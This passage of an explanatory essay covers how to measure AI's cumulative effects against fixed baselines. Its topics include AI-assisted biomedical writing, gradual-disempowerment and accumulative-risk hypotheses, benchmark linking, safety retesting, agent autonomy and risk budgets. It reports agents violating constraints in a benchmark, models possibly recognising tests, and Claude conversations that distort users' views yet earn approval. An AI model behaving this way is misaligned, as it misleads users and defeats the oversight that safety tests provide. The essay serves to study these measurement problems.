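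*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the same gap in many of the thresholds that such trials are meant to inform. It also summarises interviews in which 16 people who have run these trials described shifting user baselines as a recurring difficulty.

The tools available to comparison groups have changed, so researchers now have to block some of them. Neither of the two novice trials compared people using ordinary search with people using search without AI, so the effect of this change on any trial's result is unknown. Researchers could measure it by adding a group with ordinary search, but they would need more participants, and Hong's trial was already too small to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks.

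Replacing the comparison group with a forecast would be cheaper but risky. Before Hong's trial, a panel of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, almost twice the actual rate. If the trial had used that forecast in place of the internet group, AI would have appeared to cut the success rate by more than half.

### Counting AI-written papers without a comparison group

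A projection can work better when there are years of data from before AI. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 15.1 million abstracts. The idea came from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

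For each word, the study calculated the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, then extended that trend to get an expected share for 2024. A word's excess use is the gap between its actual and expected shares. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing the more common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of all abstracts had gone through a language model.

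To catch abstracts that used other typical AI words, the researchers counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6%, and a set of ten common words gave 13.4%. They concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. Earlier years provided a check on the method. From 2013 to 2019, no single word had an excess above one percentage point, and the large jumps during the pandemic came almost entirely from words about the subject, such as "coronavirus".

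The true share could be much higher, because some authors who use AI would have written the same words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a word, *p* the share expected without AI and *β* the share written with AI's help. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, *q* could be no higher than (1 − *β*)*p* + *β*. Therefore:

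*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the formula gives at least 17/67, or 25%. The researchers then used sets of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. Their estimates for about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, published from 2017 to 2025, rise quickly:

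| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A full paper counts as AI-assisted if AI helped with any part of it, even if only with light editing. The estimates are consistent with a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write.

A comparison group of recent papers written without AI would be hard to find. By December 2025, only about one in nine full papers showed no sign of AI help. Those papers are also unlikely to be typical, since estimated AI use over the whole of 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. The projection avoids this selection problem by relying on papers from before AI became common.

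Its weakness is that nobody can observe how people would have written in 2025 without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that extending the 2018 to 2022 trend in a straight line becomes less reliable with each passing year. People may pick up words that AI uses often, or avoid them so they don't sound like AI. There is some evidence that people have begun to copy AI's vocabulary in speech, but word counts alone can't distinguish people who copy AI's vocabulary from people who use AI to write.

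A small error in the baseline can greatly change the estimate of AI use. In 2022, 83% of full papers contained at least one word from one large set, and in 2025, 95% did. If the share without AI had stayed at 83%, AI would have helped with at least 71% of the 2025 papers. If people had picked up enough of the words on their own to raise that share to 88%, the minimum would be 58%. The researchers tested their formula on simulated papers, and its estimates were within two percentage points of the true share, but the simulation assumed that people's own vocabulary had not changed.

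The sudden change in published vocabulary is well established, and AI is by far the most likely cause. People have plausibly also changed how they write when they aren't using AI, but the two research teams didn't measure this in these papers. Both teams expect this change to be smaller and slower than the effect of using AI directly. That seems reasonable for 2024 but will be harder to assume in 2030.

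### When the new baseline is better

A changed comparison group may also be a sign of progress. Before AI, authors outside the mainly English-speaking countries used the marker words less often than authors in those countries. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. If this reflects clearer English, AI has removed a disadvantage for these authors that was unrelated to the quality of their research, although word counts can't show whether the papers became easier to read.

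The less experienced Norwegian doctors provide better evidence of an improvement, because they found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. If their hospitals adopted the tool permanently and a new one raised the rate to 41%, the new tool would add only 1.5 percentage points. A hospital deciding whether to buy it should use that figure, because a comparison with 31.9% would credit the new tool with a benefit the old one already provides.

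Losing a skill can also be acceptable if patients do better with the tool than they did before it was introduced. That wasn't the case for the Polish doctors, who found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had AI and later in 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. If the rate with AI had been 34%, patients would have been better off than before, and the lost skill would have mattered mainly when the tool failed or was unavailable.

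Budzyń and colleagues could make that comparison only because the centres had records from the autumn of 2021. A hospital that began recording its detection rate after installing the tool would have only the 22.4% without AI and the 25.3% with it, and would conclude that AI had helped. Some online platforms keep a long-term control group to make similar comparisons.

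## Measuring total change across many AI releases

A long-term control group can show the combined effect of all of a platform's releases on its users. Two recent hypotheses concern the combined effect of many AI systems on whole societies. Both describe a catastrophe that no single release causes.

### How small changes could end in catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways that AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable system causes this suddenly. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until society collapses after an event it would otherwise have survived.

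Her mechanism starts with different AI systems doing local damage. The damage spreads through institutions that depend on one another, and problems from separate sources make each other worse. Meanwhile, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption does more harm than it would have done earlier.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get into systems through ordinary household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another.

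Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag in which society partly recovers several times but becomes more fragile overall. Someone who compared only two neighbouring dates might see one of the recoveries and conclude that things were improving.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society without any AI system seeking power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and people may also find it harder to get their way by voting or spending. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, as when companies that no longer need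 workers use their wealth to influence laws.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would gain support if, as AI spread, shocks of a similar size did more damage or the damage took longer to repair. For example, a cyberattack might close a region's hospitals for two days in 2026, and a comparable one might close them for ten days in 2031. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes of the longer closure, such as ageing equipment. Gradual disempowerment would gain support if governments that came to rely less on taxing wages also became less responsive to their voters. A fall in wages alone would not be enough, because the money might go to other people.

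### Whether people would notice and respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues against Kulveit's hypothesis that if AI systems do all the work but people own them, the income goes to the owners. A few people might become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose their power, and there are few enough leaders to agree on a response. The essay estimates that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

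Defenders of the hypothesis doubt that formal power would still give people real control. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that kings lost much of their power suddenly, through civil wars and revolutions. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's team added that even if everyone had an AI representative fully on their side, people might still fail to solve problems that require cooperation. For example, everyone could want a slower race but be afraid to slow down first.

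To tell the two outcomes apart, researchers would have to check whether owners and officials could still stop a harmful policy when they wanted to. If they could, power would have become concentrated in human hands. Repeated failure by people who understood the harm and wanted to stop it would fit Kulveit's hypothesis better.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both hypotheses for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out resistance from society. People organise against technologies they dislike, governments change course, and conflict over AI could interrupt its spread long before the final stage. He thinks the future is more likely to branch or reverse than to slide steadily towards catastrophe. This is a serious objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which the damage builds up for years without meaningful opposition, but it does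 not show that resistance would be strong or early enough to prevent catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with different bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can respond to a slow change as it emerges, with better information than they have now. That works only if someone detects the change, and a society that judges each year by the one before may fail to notice it.

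### Long-term control groups

One of the best-known long-term control groups comes from Twitter. In 2016, the company began using machine learning to choose and order the posts in people's home timelines. It kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In a study published in 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the new timeline.

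One study measured how much further politicians' posts travelled among users with the ranking algorithm than among users without it. An amplification of 0% means no difference, and 100% means twice the reach. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%.

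Huszár and colleagues used data from 2020, when Twitter had been changing its algorithm for four years. Because the control group had never received the algorithm, they could measure the combined effect of the algorithm and all its updates.

However, the control group still saw posts by people whose own timelines were ranked, and the ranking may have influenced what those people wrote and shared. The study therefore measured the effect of one person going without the algorithm while nearly everyone else kept it, and could not show how Twitter would have developed without ranking. A control group for a chatbot would have the same weakness, since people who never used it would still read emails it wrote for others and compete with its users for jobs.

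### Why measured steps may not add up

If each change is measured exactly, from the state just before it, the steps add up to the total. Real tests have measurement error, and approval rules favour releases whose tests underestimate the harm. Suppose every proposed release causes one additional serious error per million uses. Each test has a standard error of 1, and a reviewer approves any release with a measured rise of 1 or less. About half the releases pass, and their average measured rise is only about 0.2. After ten approvals, the measured rises add up to about 2, but the true total is 10. A large control group still using the original version would reveal the difference.

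Changes can also interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the total. For example, if two safety filters each independently catch 90% of dangerous requests, 1% get past both. Suppose two teams each test removing a different filter, at the same time but on separate groups of users. Each team finds that 10% of dangerous requests now get through, a rise of 9 percentage points. Adding the two results suggests a total rise of 18 points, but removing both filters lets every dangerous request through, a rise of 99 points. If the second team had waited until the first filter was gone, its test would have shown the rise from 10% to 100%.

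A short test also misses effects that take time to appear, such as a gradual loss of skill.

AI developers could keep a small random group of consenting users on an older model. Such a group would be hard to maintain because its members could switch to a rival's chatbot for better answers. It might also be wrong to deny them important safety improvements. The developer would have to set up the group before the releases it wants to measure together, since it can't later find people who have never used those releases.

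### Linking old tests to new ones

Researchers replace a test once models answer nearly every question correctly, so newer scores can't be compared with older ones. Otherwise, repeating the same test on every model would be simpler than keeping a control group.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use models that took more than one test to put all the tests on a single scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which educators use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, each test a difficulty *D*, and each test a slope *α*, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve:

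expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a formula in which a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Here is an invented case with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. Only the middle model took both.

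| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | Not taken | 110 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 130 |
| Latest | Not taken | 73% | 150 |

The first model scored 50% on the old test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, and both are set at 110. The middle model scored 88% on the old test, which puts its capability 20 points higher, at 130. It scored 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above the model's capability, at 140. The latest model scored 73% on the new test, which puts its capability 10 points above the test's difficulty, at 150. The total gain from the first model to the latest is 40 points, although they never took the same test.

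The formula also predicts that the latest model would score 98% on the old test. On that test, the second step would be a gain of only 10 percentage points, compared with 38 for the first, even though the two steps are equal on the common scale.

An error in the link affects everything after it. If the middle model had seen some of the new test's questions in training and scored 50%, the new test would seem easier than it is. The latest model's estimated capability would fall to 140, and the measured total gain would shrink by a quarter. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting all the models and tests together. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about capability.

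Ho and colleagues' estimates, based on 179 models and 38 tests, show how much a comparison with only the previous model can leave out. The table gives estimates for some of OpenAI's models on the study's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60. The last column uses the study's approximate relationship between a model's capability and the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time.

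| Model | Capability | Rise over the previous row | Length of tasks compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.17 | About 2 times |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 0.51 | About 12 times |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 0.23 | About 29 times |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 0.14 | About 48 times |

The last step is only 13% of the total rise. By itself, it corresponds to tasks about 1.7 times as long.

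The method assumes that one number can describe a model, but Ho and colleagues accept that this is not really true. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. A general index could therefore rise slowly while one dangerous skill improved quickly. Capability also does not measure harm, because a more capable model may have better safeguards.

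### Putting safety results on one scale

The closest equivalent for safety is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which applies the same family of methods to existing safety tests, including tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. It uses many models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is, and can then recover a model's overall score from a small fraction of the questions. Its statistics also help detect changes in behaviour. For example, a model that refuses subtle harmful requests but complies with obvious ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its average score is normal.

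A shared scale would make it easier to add up changes in safety, but safety is probably harder to reduce to one number than capability. A model can become better at refusing dangerous requests and worse at telling the truth. Scores could also rise only because newer models recognise tests more often.

Studies that repeat the same safety tests on several generations of models show why the whole series matters. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five of the newer models and rose in four, so the direction of change could not be inferred from the fact that a model was newer.

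Comparing only the first and last models can also mislead. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write code that works and how often they write code that is also secure. For the Chinese developers Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest models than in the first ones, but it had widened in between. This widening appeared only when researchers gave each model 50 attempts at a task, not when they gave it one. People using the middle versions could therefore get secure code less often than the first and last models would suggest. A fixed baseline works best when evaluators also report results for every later version. The strictest policy for medical software similarly compares an update with every previously approved version.

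### Whether old models can be tested again

When developers replace a safety test, they can still compare new models with old ones by running the new test on the old models, but only if they have kept those models. An old score is an unreliable guide to how a new version will perform. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four families of open chat models through eight version changes. From one version to the next, scores typically moved by about 13 percentage points on fairness tests, 12 on a truthfulness test, and 7 on safety tests. Fairness and safety scores tended to rise, and truthfulness scores tended to fall. Eight changes are too few to establish a general rate, but they are enough to show that a new version needs its own tests.

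Anyone can still download these open models and test them again, but outsiders who want to retest a closed model depend on its developer. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so those models can be tested later, but only by researchers to whom Anthropic gives access.

Researchers also need to know exactly which model they are testing. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that six publish safety comparisons between versions. However, a model name may not identify a single version. Fable 5's safeguards changed in August without a change of name, and Google offers Gemini names that always point to the latest stable version. A researcher who repeats a test under such a name a year later may think the old model's behaviour has drifted, when the name now refers to a different model.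 Recording the exact version and date of each test avoids this mistake.

Published comparisons often cover only the change from one release to the next. Google's document for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes relative to Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's for Llama 4 gives results relative to Llama 3.3. A developer could report the total change directly by keeping one early model as a reference and running it through each new set of tests.

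### How much independence people give AI

Usage records add to capability tests by showing what people let models do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, looked at how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical stretch remained around 45 seconds, so an average user would have noticed little change.

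The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model. Comparing the weeks before and after any one release would therefore have missed most of it. Anthropic took the smoothness as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many had stopped checking every action and were watching for trouble instead. Approval rates alone would make their oversight look weaker than it was.

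These figures cover one company's product over a few months, and they start when people were already using agents widely, so they can't show how much independence people have handed over since 2021. They also don't measure whether people could take it back, which matters more for gradual disempowerment than how long an agent works.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring how far individuals lose control. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could lead people to believe false things, adopt judgements that were not their own or act against their values. In some conversations, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including emojis and when to send them, and apparently sent what Claude wrote. Severe cases of the most common kind, in which Claude might distort a person's view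 of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases each day.

Sharma and colleagues measured the trend over time using conversations that people had rated. In these conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the models caused the rise, because the people giving feedback may have changed.

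A change in the mix of conversations can create a trend by itself. Suppose 2% of personal conversations and 0.2% of programming conversations are concerning. If the personal share of rated conversations grows from 30% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 0.74% to 1.1%, even though the rate for each kind stayed the same. Researchers can correct for this by tracking each kind separately or keeping the mix constant.

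People gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that relied on user ratings to spot the problem could mistake it for an improvement. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this loss from the one Kulveit described, which would be more permanent and affect whole institutions. Someone who sends an AI-written message today can still write the next one themselves, but many such choices could make that less likely.

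### Risk models that start without AI

To turn measurements of models into an estimate of harm, researchers need a model of how the harm happens. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a way to build one in six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the danger.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those parts for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
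4. Choose evidence about AI models, such as test scores, that should affect the estimates.
5. Ask experts how much each level of performance would change each part.
6. Combine the parts, including the uncertainty in each, into an estimate of total harm.

For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Suppose that without AI, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a release raises each of the four parts by 5%, expected damage rises by 22%, to $24.3 million. After three such releases it is about $36 million, or 80% above the level without AI. A reviewer who looked at each part of each release separately would see twelve increases of 5%.

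Because the baseline stays the same, the model can show this total after any number of releases. People can also check its predictions against the yearly figures. If it forecasts ten times as much damage and those figures barely change, something in the model is wrong.

The method has been tried mainly on cyberattacks. Its developers also want it to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they note that the estimates are hard to test because there is little data linking AI to actual harm. Much therefore depends on the experts' judgement, though the developers are also exploring language models as estimators. The total covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include.

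The method is not meant for harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption of the job market, so it can't yet be used to test gradual disempowerment or Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Unlike a cyberattack, which has a beginning, a sequence of steps and a cost, a slow loss of trust in institutions has no sequence to break into parts.

### Risk budgets and how to game them

An estimate of total risk does not limit it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would keep estimating a deployed AI system's risk and intervene to hold it within a budget. They define risk as expected harm over a chosen period, and divide it among the system's training data, hardware and models:

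*R* ≈ *R*(data) + *R*(hardware) + *R*(models)

Each part has its own maximum, and the three maximums add up to the total budget. If the maximums are 4, 2 and 4 units, a system with risks of 3, 1 and 5 is within the total of 10 but exceeds the limit of 4 for models. CENTRY would then try to reduce the risk from models, for example by restricting which model the system can use.

Nobody can observe these risks directly, so CENTRY infers them in a repeating cycle. It predicts how the AI system will behave, measures how far the real behaviour differs from the prediction, estimates which part of the system could explain the difference, and updates itself. The cycle is meant to keep all three risks within their limits with high probability over a set number of future steps.

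Banerjee and Raju support the proposal with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example. The proofs depend on demanding assumptions: CENTRY must observe everything the AI system receives and does, accurately estimate the chance of breaking a limit, and have a working intervention available. An AI system that behaved well for months and then caused a rare disaster might give CENTRY little warning. Banerjee and Raju also accept that it may be impossible to tell the three sources apart by observing behaviour alone. The division of the budget is therefore partly a matter of convention.

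The budget limits the current risk from one system, so it does not yet solve the problem of many releases. A developer with a budget of 10 units per system could run five systems at 9 units each, for a total of 45, without exceeding any limit. The American rules on air pollution avoid this by making every new plant in an area share one allowance. A budget for AI releases would need the same feature, and its designers would have to close several other gaps:

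| How a developer could stay within the budget | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Divide one service into several systems, each with its own budget | One budget for everything the developer runs |
| Count expected harm over a month instead of a year | A fixed period, the same for every release |
| Blame harm on users or outside tools, which the basic version leaves out | Extra parts of the budget for these sources |
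| Ask for a larger budget with each release | A limit set in advance by someone else |
| Choose the most favourable of several risk estimates | An estimate by an independent body |

Anthropic could base a shared budget on its Risk Reports, which already cover all its released models together. A budget for the whole industry would also need rules for dividing it. If it went to whoever applied first, developers would have a reason to release early, before rivals used it up.

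Adding up expected harm works best when each system causes harm independently. If one system weakens a society's defences and another exploits the weakness, the total harm can be much greater than the sum of their separate harms. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that systems that are each within their limits can become dangerous in combination. Banerjee and Raju's formula can include extra terms for such interactions, but researchers would first have to measure their strength.
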